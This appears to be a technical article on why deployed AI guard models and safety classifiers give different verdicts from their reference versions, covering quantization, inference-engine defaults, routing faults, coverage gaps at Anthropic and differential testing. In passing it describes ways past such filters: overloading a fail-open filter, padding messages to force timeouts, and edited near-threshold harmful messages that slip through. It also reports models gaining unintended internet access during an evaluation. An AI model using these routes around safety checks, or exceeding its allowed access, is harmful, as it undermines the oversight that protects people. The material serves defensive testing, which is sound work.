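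Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran 350 requests alone and then in changing batches. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost never matched for long afterwards. A filter whose score comes from the first token stops before most of these divergences begin.

A different token doesn't necessarily change the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tests a reasoning filter with 3 billion weights by generating five chains of reasoning for each input and comparing their verdicts. Two chains for the same input disagreed on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs. Because the software deliberately picked tokens at random, these figures measure sampling noise rather than how often differences in arithmetic change a verdict.

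They do allow a rough estimate. The filter wrote about 238 tokens per verdict. If arithmetic had a 0.1% chance of changing each token, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.999<sup>238</sup>, or about 21%. If a changed chain then altered the verdict as often as a resampled one, about 0.5% of text verdicts would change. The 0.1% is an assumption, and a team would have to measure the actual rate for its own model and hardware.

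Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat its random choices, but it doesn't remove this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a seed controls how the software samples from the probabilities, while batches and hardware can change the probabilities themselves. To measure the effect of the arithmetic alone, a team should turn sampling off and vary only the batch or the hardware.

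A chatbot's responses can also vary with its hardware and batch, so two filters applied to two live chatbots may be judging different text. Saving the responses and giving the same ones to both filters avoids this. The variation seems to have little effect on the chatbot's own safety on average. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall change in refusals when the other requests in a batch varied, although its test could only detect changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. The rare changes it did find were more often towards unsafe answers.

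### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32, but this is slow. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, LayerCast took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as ordinary BF16.

Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order. In He's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with these kernels. Their results are consistent on one type of GPU but may still differ on another. Three systems from 2026 are designed to reduce this slowdown or cover more hardware.

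| System | What it guarantees | Hardware tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | The same text in any batch, on one type of GPU | NVIDIA H100 | About 2% of speed when one request in eleven needs the guarantee, and more as that share rises |
| ReproFuse | Identical bits from the linear layers (the main matrix multiplications), across GPU types and for batches of up to 64 | NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100 | Runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
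| HEAL | No exact match, but errors small enough that answers rarely change | NVIDIA A100 and H100, AMD MI300X | 70% to 120% more time per token than BF16 |

LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, first generates text at full speed in changing batches. It then recomputes a block of tokens in a fixed arrangement, keeps those that match, and returns to the first mismatch, if any. Only requests that need consistency go through this check. The check would do little for Llama Guard, whose score comes from the first token. LLM-42 makes the first token consistent by processing the prompt without arbitrary batching, and a filter team could do this without adopting the rest of the system.

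Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, which uses basic FP32 instructions that give the same result on every GPU that follows the standard for floating-point arithmetic. It also fixes the order of addition for each matrix shape. The guarantee of identical results doesn't cover attention, and in one of twelve combinations of model and test, a single problem (0.08% of that test) still produced different text on the H100. LayerCast produced different text for at most 0.51% of problems, and ordinary BF16 did so for 31% to 100%.

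HEAL, the system from Zhu and colleagues, represents each high-precision number as a pair of 16-bit numbers, so the GPU can still use its fast matrix units. On 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, 0.06% to 0.10% of HEAL's answers differed from an FP32 reference, compared with 8% to 17% of answers in BF16. Of the three systems, only HEAL was tested on GPUs from two manufacturers. But one changed answer in 1,000 may still be too many for the most serious harm categories, and HEAL does not flag which answers will change.

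These systems can lower the noise floor, which makes the effects of quantization easier to measure, but none of them makes an 8-bit model match a BF16 one. The team also has to use the same arithmetic in both versions, because switching to batch-invariant kernels changes the scores slightly.

Most messages have wide margins, so a filter can often use a method that takes less compute. Kasa and colleagues recomputed only the low-margin predictions in a fixed setup. This caught all 44 changed labels in a held-out test and required recomputing 22% of the inputs. In the running example, about 300 of the 10,000 messages would fall within 0.3 log-odds of the threshold, if the density of 500 per unit holds that far out. The service could send those 300 to the reference version, one at a time on fixed hardware, and use its verdicts. That would also correct the verdicts that quantization had changed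 within this band, but the service would have to keep the slower version running.

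## Inference engines, routing and configuration

Two versions of a filter can also give different verdicts because of the software around the model. The inference engine may add a token to the prompt, the wrapper may parse the output incorrectly, and a routing rule may send a message to the wrong server or past the filter. Many of these faults can change a verdict even when its score is far from the threshold, which ordinary rounding almost never does.

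### Five engines with the same weights

Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026 and tested five of them against transformers, the research library used as the reference. Every engine loaded the same weights in FP16, ran on the same type of GPU, handled one request at a time and always picked the most probable token. The researchers filled in the prompt template themselves. These controls rule out quantization, batching, hardware and templates as explanations for any differences. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems.

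| Model | transformers | vLLM | SGLang | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 91.74 | 91.72 | 91.74 | 91.74 | 91.79 | 91.81 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.83 | 90.47 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.23 | 83.85 | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.53 | 74.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 78.47 | 78.32 | 78.24 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 61.87 |

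The Qwen3 models' scores barely differed between engines, but the DeepSeek model's scores differed by up to 16.6 points. Under Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer from the reference on 361 problems (27.37%), while its number of correct answers fell by only 219.

The choice of engine also affected how well a model resisted attacks. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 was robust on all of them.

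A filter that reads only the first token may vary less than these general models, but the causes Pape and colleagues traced can affect the first token too.

### Settings that the developer never chose

Two default settings caused most of the accuracy loss. Ollama added a start token to the prompt, even when configured to pass the text through unchanged. The Llama and DeepSeek templates already contain one, so those models received it twice. Removing the extra token raised accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 and 7.35 for the DeepSeek model. LMDeploy also added the token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score from 73.54% to 78.24%, almost level with the reference.

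Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Maths solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols, and turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 11.67 points.

The repetition penalty would affect a guard model differently. The engine usually divides a positive logit by the penalty if its token has already appeared. Llama Guard's instructions contain both "safe" and "unsafe", so the engine may penalise both. For the laptop message, the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" would fall from 14.1 and 16.3 to 12.8 and 14.8, and the log-odds would move from −2.2 to −2.0. Quantization sometimes shrinks log-odds in the same way, and at a threshold of 0.5 this shrinkage changes no verdicts. But a space or quotation mark before a word can make it a different token. If only "unsafe" counted as a repeat, its logit would fall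 by about 1.3 while the logit for "safe" stayed the same. The filter would then stop blocking every message it had previously blocked by a log-odds margin below about 1.3.

To catch an extra start token, a team has to record the token IDs inside the engine, because the engine may add the token after the team's own code has sent the right text. The team should also set every generation parameter explicitly, since defaults can change between releases.

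Smaller differences remained after the researchers had dealt with the defaults. Four of the engines use *prefix caching*, which saves the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This splits the computation into pieces and changes the order of additions. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score on the science test GPQA by 7 of 198 questions (3.54 points) under Ollama, but lowered it by one question under llama.cpp. Prefix caching suits guard models because the policy text comes before the conversation and is the same in every request. The first message after a restart could therefore get a slightly different score if somebody sent it again.

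The engines also break ties differently. When two tokens have identical logits, PyTorch picks the one with the lower token ID, while LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of parallel computations. BF16 makes ties more likely because it can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 1/8. If a guard model's logits are in that range and the engine keeps them in BF16, about 60 of the 10,000 messages in the running example would have equal logits for "safe" and "unsafe".

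A company that wants to reproduce published results often can't tell which inference engine produced them. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that ran open models but released no code, and only 36% of these named the engine.

### Two routes to one model

Some companies run the guard model through a service that hosts open models, or through a router that passes each request to one of several hosts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured the effect of changing hosts while testing language models as fact-checkers. Xu sent gpt-oss-120b the same claims and evidence through two routes, with the same prompt and no random sampling. For each claim, the model chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence.

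The two routes gave the same verdict on 217 of 279 cases (78%). In 28 of the 62 disagreements, the verdict changed from supported or refuted on the first route to conflicting evidence on the second, while 5 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests, so random noise is unlikely to explain it.

The cause is unknown because Xu could not control what happened inside either service. The hosts may have used different quantization, engines or hardware. Xu also ran each case only once per route, so the results don't show how often verdicts would change between repeated runs on the same route. The model reasoned before each verdict, and a guard model that answers with its first token would probably change its verdict less often.

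The second route also returned token probabilities, but they did not help predict these changes. The model gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 in every case, because it had already reached that verdict in its reasoning. When a filter reasons first like this, the margin is of little use in predicting which verdicts will depend on the route, so the team has to run both routes and compare the verdicts.

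If a filter uses a router, the operator should choose one host and turn off automatic switching, as Xu did for the main experiments. Even then, the host may change its software without notice. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers attach a fingerprint of the system to each response so that customers can detect changes.

### Output that the wrapper misreads

An engine can also reject a request before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested whether small language models could make tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program. Ollama rejected every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3. The test program retried, then saved a generic error message as the model's reply. Anyone scoring the saved conversations would have given both models 0%, although neither had run. Both models answered when Tang and Zheng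 sent the same request to llama.cpp with the same weights.

A wrapper that searches a safety filter's output for a single word could let harmful messages through. If it blocks only when the output contains "unsafe", like the one Mozilla.ai documents, it would treat an error message as a verdict of "safe". If it allows any output that contains "safe", it would allow messages with either verdict, because "unsafe" contains that word.

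A wrapper can also miss a valid answer. After Tang and Zheng turned on vLLM's tool-call parser, it missed a call from a small Qwen model because the model had put the call inside a code block. Similarly, a wrapper that checks whether the first token is "safe" or "unsafe" could fail to read an answer from a guard model that starts with "Verdict:".

*Constrained decoding* prevents such failures by allowing only tokens that fit a required format. All nine local models in the study produced a valid call in 8 of 8 trials when it was used. A filter team could allow only "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token, but then even a broken model would produce normal-looking verdicts. To detect a broken model, the team can record the total probability it gave to all other tokens before the engine excluded them. This should be close to zero in a working guard model.

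Comparing verdicts can hide all of these faults if the log records errors as "allow". In the running example, a deployed version that failed on every message would still agree with the reference version on 95% of them. The log needs to record errors separately from both verdicts.

### Errors and time limits

Testing one message at a time might miss errors that appear only under heavy traffic. Minko and colleagues sent many simultaneous requests to their filter and to their baseline, a general text-extraction model called GLiNER2. Under PyTorch, GLiNER2 returned errors on 12.95% of requests. It returned none under two other runtimes on the same GPU, and their own filter returned none under any of the three.

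The surrounding code determines what happens to a message when the filter returns an error. A system that *fails open* lets the message through, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. If the filter in the running example had GLiNER2's error rate and the errors were unrelated to content, failing open would let through about 65 of the 500 messages that the reference version blocks. Failing closed would block about 1,230 of the 9,500 that it allows. Quantization with a noise scale of 0.1 would change only about 20 decisions in each direction.

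An attacker who can overload the filter can get past it if the system fails open, or shut down the service for everyone if it fails closed. Failing closed still seems the better choice where a single missed block could help somebody build a weapon. Retrying helps with occasional faults. If errors were independent, one retry would reduce an error rate of 12.95% to 1.7%. Under heavy load, though, a second attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first, and retries add to the load.

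Time limits create the same choice. In Minko and colleagues' tests, about 5% of GLiNER2's requests took at least two seconds under PyTorch, compared with fewer than 1% under TensorRT. With a two-second limit like Cloudflare's, PyTorch would fail to return a verdict in time for about one request in twenty, even if both runtimes computed identical scores. Longer messages usually take longer to process, so a user might be able to cause a timeout by padding a request with irrelevant text.

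The comparison with the reference version should include a run at realistic traffic with the production time limits. The team can then count separately the verdicts that changed because the scores differed and those that changed because no score arrived in time.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic published a technical postmortem on 17 September, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). The faults affected general language models, but a filter running on the same servers could have been affected too.

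The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The third-party summary *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the share as 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so after one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Google's cloud service Vertex AI, the error affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

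On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began to corrupt some output. The models occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Separate notes, also titled *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, list the symptoms as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. InfoQ (2025) reports that the problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

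The third fault was in the compiler that turns a model's code into TPU instructions. A change to Anthropic's code exposed an old compiler bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. As a result, for almost two weeks, Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes chose the wrong tokens.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline. One reason, according to the postmortem quoted in Willison's blog post (2025), is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." An evaluation that grades only the final answer gives full credit to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Averages also hide faults that affect a small share of requests. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and a fifth of those answers became wrong, the overall score would fall by only 0.16 percentage points.

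User reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to investigate the conversations behind the complaints.

A guard model's first token is its verdict, so later tokens can't correct a bad one. Faults that corrupt the first token are therefore more dangerous in a filter, but also easier to find, because a team can send the same messages to every hardware platform and compare the verdicts. The test needs many separate sessions, since sticky routing might send a thousand messages from one session to the same server. The team also needs to repeat it on each platform after a repair, because a fix may not reach every platform at once. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September, but FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* reports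 that the rollout on Amazon's Bedrock service ended on 18 September.

A later set of faults lay outside the inference layer. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three product changes were the cause, each affecting a different part of the traffic at a different time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API, through which developers reach the models directly, was unaffected. Tests sent to the API would therefore have missed the faults. For this reason, a filter team should send its test messages through the same apps and services that its users use.

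### Eleven months without the classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate the answers. The company disclosed this in its Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

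The Next Web reports that the gap came from one flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging. The classifiers left no record of what they would have flagged, so nobody could find it later without going back to the raw transcripts. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted these people.

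Anthropic went back and had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

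Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But its previous Risk Report, from February, did not cover these platforms, and the company has since changed that report's risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

The classifiers may have worked perfectly throughout. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report lists automated evaluations and red-teaming among the tests of its classifiers. Such tests measure *correct function*, meaning whether the filter gives the right verdict on the text it receives. *Coverage* is the share of the traffic requiring a check that the filter actually checks. Coverage was zero on the feedback platforms, and testing the classifiers on more examples could not have revealed that.

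Comparing a deployed filter with its reference version has the same limitation. Even a bit-identical copy blocks nothing in traffic that never reaches it. If a filter checks a share *c* of all harmful messages and catches a share *r* of those it checks, then

$$\text{share of harmful messages blocked} = c \times r.$$

If a tenth of harmful English responses bypassed Llama Guard 3, the share blocked would fall from 93.1% to 83.8%. The drop could be larger or smaller than the share of total traffic bypassing the filter suggests, because harmful messages may be more or less common in that traffic.

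Measuring coverage requires a count that doesn't come from the filter. An operator can compare the number of verdicts with the number of messages the chat model answered, separately for each app, platform and customer group. For Anthropic's feedback platforms, this comparison would have shown zero verdicts for millions of messages. The lack of flags was also a clue, since red-teamers and Anthropic's own teams had produced more than 1,100 high-risk transcripts on those systems.

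One flag should never control both blocking and logging. A red-teaming exercise may need blocking turned off, but the filter can still compute and record its verdicts. The records would then show how much traffic was exempt and what the filter would have blocked.

The same platforms had a second gap. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and was accessible without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed this route the day it learned of it.

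Anthropic thinks the classifier gap makes other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, describes another problem that was discovered late. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only during a large review afterwards.

Counting verdicts alone would still miss errors like the misrouting of 2025, because a misrouted message may get a verdict from a server with unapproved settings. Each log entry should therefore identify the model, engine and configuration that produced the verdict, so that the operator can count only the messages that the approved version checked.

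## Differential testing of the two versions

*Differential testing* means running two implementations on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs. It can catch faults as different as a rule that stops matching and a badly rounded weight, because either can make the deployed version's output differ from the reference version's on the same message. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* after using it for several years on C compilers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation.

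Differential testing can find bugs without anyone working out the right answers in advance. A computer can easily generate a million programs to try on a compiler, but nobody can work out by hand what each one should print. McKeeman ran every program through several compilers and treated any difference in the results as a possible bug. A filter team already has a second implementation, the reference version, and its verdict is the expected answer, so the messages need no labels. McKeeman suggests the same approach for replacing an old compiler with a new one that has to behave identically. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google use differential testing to run the same input through two versions of a program.

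*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that no general method can find a differing input for every pair of programs, because the problem is undecidable. Whether testing finds a difference therefore depends heavily on which messages the team tries.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the reference version. Save its weights, code, policy text, settings and library versions, and change none of them until the comparison is over.
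2. Run the reference version twice on the same messages to measure its noise floor, and do the same with the deployed version.
3. Send each test message through both versions. Save what every stage produces, from the rules that matched to the final action, and record errors separately.
4. Compare the saved outputs stage by stage. Everything up to the token IDs should match exactly, and the scores should match within the tolerance.
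5. For each difference, find the first stage at which the outputs differ.
6. Shrink the message to the shortest one that still produces the difference.
7. Classify the difference as a fault, an intended change, rounding or noise.
8. Repair the faults, add the shortened messages to a permanent test set, and run both versions again on fresh messages.

The team should compare the two versions at each stage, even when their verdicts agree. A missing line break in the template might change only a few verdicts in a thousand, but it shows up in the filled-in template for the first message.

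To confirm where a difference starts, the team can feed the reference version's token IDs into the deployed model. If the verdicts then agree, the cause is in a step that runs before the model. If they still differ, the cause is in the model or in the code that reads its output.

McKeeman's shrinking program tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each one that preserved the failure. It typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. A filter team can shorten a message in the same way, deleting sentences and then words. Deleting words also changes the model's score, so the team has to check that the two versions still differ at the same stage on the shortened message. Shrinking works well for differences caused by rules or text handling but helps little with rounding differences,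 which aren't caused by any particular word.

One fault can produce thousands of differences between the two versions, and random tests will keep finding it until somebody fixes it. Grouping the differences by the first stage where the versions disagree saves much of the work of diagnosing them. Rerunning the tests after a repair requires fresh messages, because the repair may work on the old ones and still fail on similar ones.

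A filter team should also vary the settings that operators can change, such as thresholds and category lists. When McKeeman's team began generating random compiler options, the first test showed that one compiler couldn't compile its own header files. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, a single flag was enough to switch off the classifiers.

### Where the test messages come from

| Source | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
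|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Those that ordinary users run into, including ones nobody thought to test | Those that only rare attacks or new kinds of user would trigger |
| Labelled safety sets | Missed blocks on known kinds of harm | Most faults involving odd formatting, long texts or rare scripts |
| Mutations (small edits to real messages) | Mistakes with spaces, case, accents and length | Those that need a different kind of message |
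| Grammar-based generation | Mistakes in rules for structured data, such as card numbers | Anything the grammar cannot produce |
| Coverage-guided generation | Crashes and mistakes in rarely used parts of the text-handling code | Most changes inside the model |
| Search for small margins | Verdicts changed by quantization or the order of additions | Those that affect only messages with wide margins |

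Generated and recorded inputs reveal different discrepancies between two versions. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon replaced the engine that decides, over a billion times per second, whether to allow or deny a request to its cloud services. The team's handwritten input generators exercised about 83% of the instructions and exposed 13 differences between the old engine and an early specification of the new one. During 2023 the team ran both engines on live requests, with only the old engine's decisions taking effect. They started with 0.1% of requests and eventually covered all of them.

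The live requests exposed seven more mismatches. In one case, the developers had dropped milliseconds from dates and times, thinking them unnecessary, but the milliseconds sometimes changed the decision. Other mismatches involved wildcards and Unicode text. The eighth version tested this way agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> requests, and Amazon put it into service in 2024.

Random characters make poor tests. In McKeeman's work, they rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so his team moved up through seven levels of input, ending with programs that resembled real ones. The levels for a filter might run from random bytes, through valid text in many scripts and well-formed card numbers, to requests a person might send. The ContextForge tests use only ASCII text, so they leave out most scripts.

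A coverage-guided generator records which code each input triggers, then keeps and alters the inputs that reach new code. This works for text-handling code, which takes different branches for different messages. A neural network runs almost the same instructions on every message, so code coverage reveals little about the model.

Language models can now write many of these tests. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool for translating C programs into Rust. For 68 C libraries, a model wrote equivalence tests that covered 88% of the branches on average and were about as useful to the translator as tests written by experts.

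The same project shows why a team needs such tests. The tool translated about 112,000 lines of C into Rust without using a test suite. The Rust compiled, but one command crashed immediately, partly because the new code compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents. A developer working with an AI assistant spent about eight hours getting the benchmark script to run.

When testing the model itself, messages with small margins are the most informative. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) tested an image classifier with 6-bit weights. Its accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, but 5.3% of all its decisions changed, and 24.5% of those with small margins did.

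In the running example, quantization with a noise scale of 0.1 changes about 40 of 10,000 verdicts, nearly all of them among the 300 or so messages within 0.3 log-odds of the threshold. Testing those 300 would find nearly all 40 changes, while testing 300 messages chosen at random would find about one. To find those 300, the team has to score all 10,000 with the reference version, but it needs to run the deployed version on only the 300. The 13% disagreement rate among these messages is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. The team also needs to test a random sample, since a broken rule can change a verdict at any distance from the threshold.

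If recorded traffic contains too few messages that score near the threshold, the team can create more by editing existing messages. Some of these will be harmful requests that the deployed version wrongly allows. The team should restrict access to them, because people could use them to bypass the filter.

### Tools for neural networks

*DeepXplore* (2017) brought differential testing to neural networks. It introduced *neuron coverage*, roughly the share of a network's internal units that at least one test input activates, as a substitute for code coverage. The tool searches for inputs that raise this share and make several similar networks disagree. It needs access to the networks' weights and uses gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Quantized models often don't provide gradients.

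Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019), in *CRADLE*, tested the software that runs a model. They ran 30 trained models on three libraries and found 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies. One bug was in batch normalisation, a step that divides a value's distance from the mean μ by a measure of spread. The correct formula is on the left and the faulty one on the right, where *v* is the variance and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero:

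$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}} \qquad\qquad \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.001 and a variance of 1, the correct and faulty divisors are 1.0005 and 1.001, so the mistake hardly matters. With a variance of 0.0001, they are 0.033 and 0.011, and the faulty code returns a result three times too large. The bug led one model to classify 580 of 5,000 images inconsistently. A dog-breed recognition model also gave inconsistent answers, although its accuracy was 29.9% on both libraries.

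Two of the libraries always gave slightly different results, so Pham and colleagues could not require identical numbers. To locate a bug, they compared the values inside the network step by step and looked for a sudden jump in the difference. A filter team can do the same when both models receive identical tokens but return very different scores.

*DiffChaser* (2019) looks for inputs on which a model and its compressed copy disagree, using only the models' outputs. It repeatedly alters and combines images, favouring those for which the two leading classes are almost tied, because similar models usually disagree only near their decision boundaries. Finding one disagreement can still take thousands of queries. At WildGuard's 0.744 seconds per message, 1,000 queries would take about 12 minutes.

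*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a chat model can refuse a harmful request at one numerical precision and answer it at another. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five inference engines, the software that runs language models. More than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, so a test that only checks whether the engine keeps running would miss them.

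Other tools test the compilers that rearrange a network's operations to make it faster. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) uses the compilers' own test files to generate networks that trigger particular optimisations in TVM and ONNX Runtime. *ProCerDCL* (2026) is meant to give a probabilistic guarantee about such optimisations without access to the compiler's internals.

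*DiFR* (2025) compares a model running on a server with a trusted copy. Two models can choose the same token even though their internal values differ, so the method compares compressed records of those values. It could detect 4-bit quantization in an 8-billion-weight Llama model using about one to four tokens, so it could help with a guard model whose verdict is a single token. But a difference in internal values doesn't mean any verdict has changed, so the team still has to compare verdicts.

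### Amazon's Cedar

The best documented example of the whole method comes from Cedar, an open-source language for stating who may do what in an application. Developers write policies that permit or forbid actions, and an engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote the engine twice, as a short, readable model in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving things about them, and as a production version in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust version 15,693, partly because the Rust version also has optimisations, detailed error messages and a parser. The model was fast enough for heavy testing, taking a median of 6 microseconds per authorization decision, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

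If a program generates policies and requests independently, most policies will refer to users or files that don't exist, and the tests will mainly exercise error handling. To avoid this, the Cedar generator first creates a schema, which lists the kinds of users, files and actions. It then creates data that fit the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to those data. A second generator allows some kinds of mistakes, so that the tests also cover error handling. Each test program runs for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

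| Test | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean make the same authorization decision | 6 |
| Rust and Lean accept the same policies as valid | 4 |
| Printing a policy and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| A policy accepted as valid never causes a type error | 3 |

Only the faults in the first two rows came from comparing the versions. The other 11 came from *property-based tests*, which check that a rule always holds for a single program. These tests are useful for code that has no second version.

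One of the ten differences arose because the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, as in the earlier example of long Bangla messages. The Cedar team eventually removed the length feature because it confused users. Another difference arose because the Rust version accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected. In a third case, the model was wrong. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* reports that the Amazon researchers sometimes treated the Rust code as the standard and corrected the model to match it.

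Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that the tests missed. Three occurred only on inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce. One of these made the policy checker run forever, and the team found it only while trying to prove that the checker always stops. The other six either were in functions the tests never called or involved malformed input that the generators didn't systematically produce.

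Code coverage overstated how thorough the tests were. One generator reached every line, but in a typical run of another, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just the constant "true" or "false" and tested very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%. A filter team could make a similar mistake by generating thousands of messages that are all far from the filter's decision boundary.

Good generators take a lot of work to write and maintain. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that the Cedar team took about six months to write a working draft of its generator, which was about 5,400 lines long. Developers then had to change it in 39 of the next 41 months. Ng and colleagues derived a generator automatically from a formal description of valid policies and proved facts about how often it produces certain inputs. These proofs matter because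 a generator that can produce every number in theory may almost never produce one above 30 in practice. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, makes the comparison a condition of releasing a new version of Cedar.

An authorization engine is easier to test than a learned filter. Its inputs have a strict format, while a filter has to read whatever people type. When the two engines give different results, somebody made a mistake or understood the language differently, and a developer can usually fix the difference by changing some code. A quantized guard model can give a different verdict without any such error. No single weight is responsible, and retraining compressed models on these cases has had limited success.

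Testing a guard model also takes far longer. A model as slow as WildGuard, judging one message at a time, can get through about 29,000 in six hours. It is therefore sensible to test the rules, normalisation and tokenizer on millions of generated messages without the model, and to run the model only on a few thousand well-chosen ones.

### Intended changes and DIFFER

Differential testing is harder when the new version is supposed to behave differently in some ways. *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool for this situation. The user provides some inputs for features that should stay the same and others for features that should change. DIFFER reports when the two versions unexpectedly behave differently on the first group or unexpectedly behave the same on the second. Users can also define differences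 to ignore, such as timestamps.

Trail of Bits and GrammaTech used DIFFER to evaluate ten tools that remove unneeded features from programs. The tools produced 90 altered versions of 20 programs, and DIFFER found failures in 71% of the altered versions. In 39 versions (43%), a feature that should have been removed was still there. Another 25 (28%) crashed or gave wrong results in features that should have stayed the same.

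The 28% figure is more relevant to a filter team because it measures unintended damage. But these tools cut code out of programs, often without access to the source code, which is riskier than an ordinary rewrite. The idea of testing for expected differences applies more directly. If the deployed filter is supposed to block a new term, the two versions should give different verdicts on messages containing that term, and matching verdicts mean the change didn't work.

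### When both versions share an error

Two programs can agree and both be wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied this in 1986, when some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by running several independently written versions and taking a majority vote. The expected gain depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, then ran every version on a million random tests.

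The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, far more often than independent failures would explain. On two of those tests, eight failed. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult places, such as the geometry of three points on a straight line.

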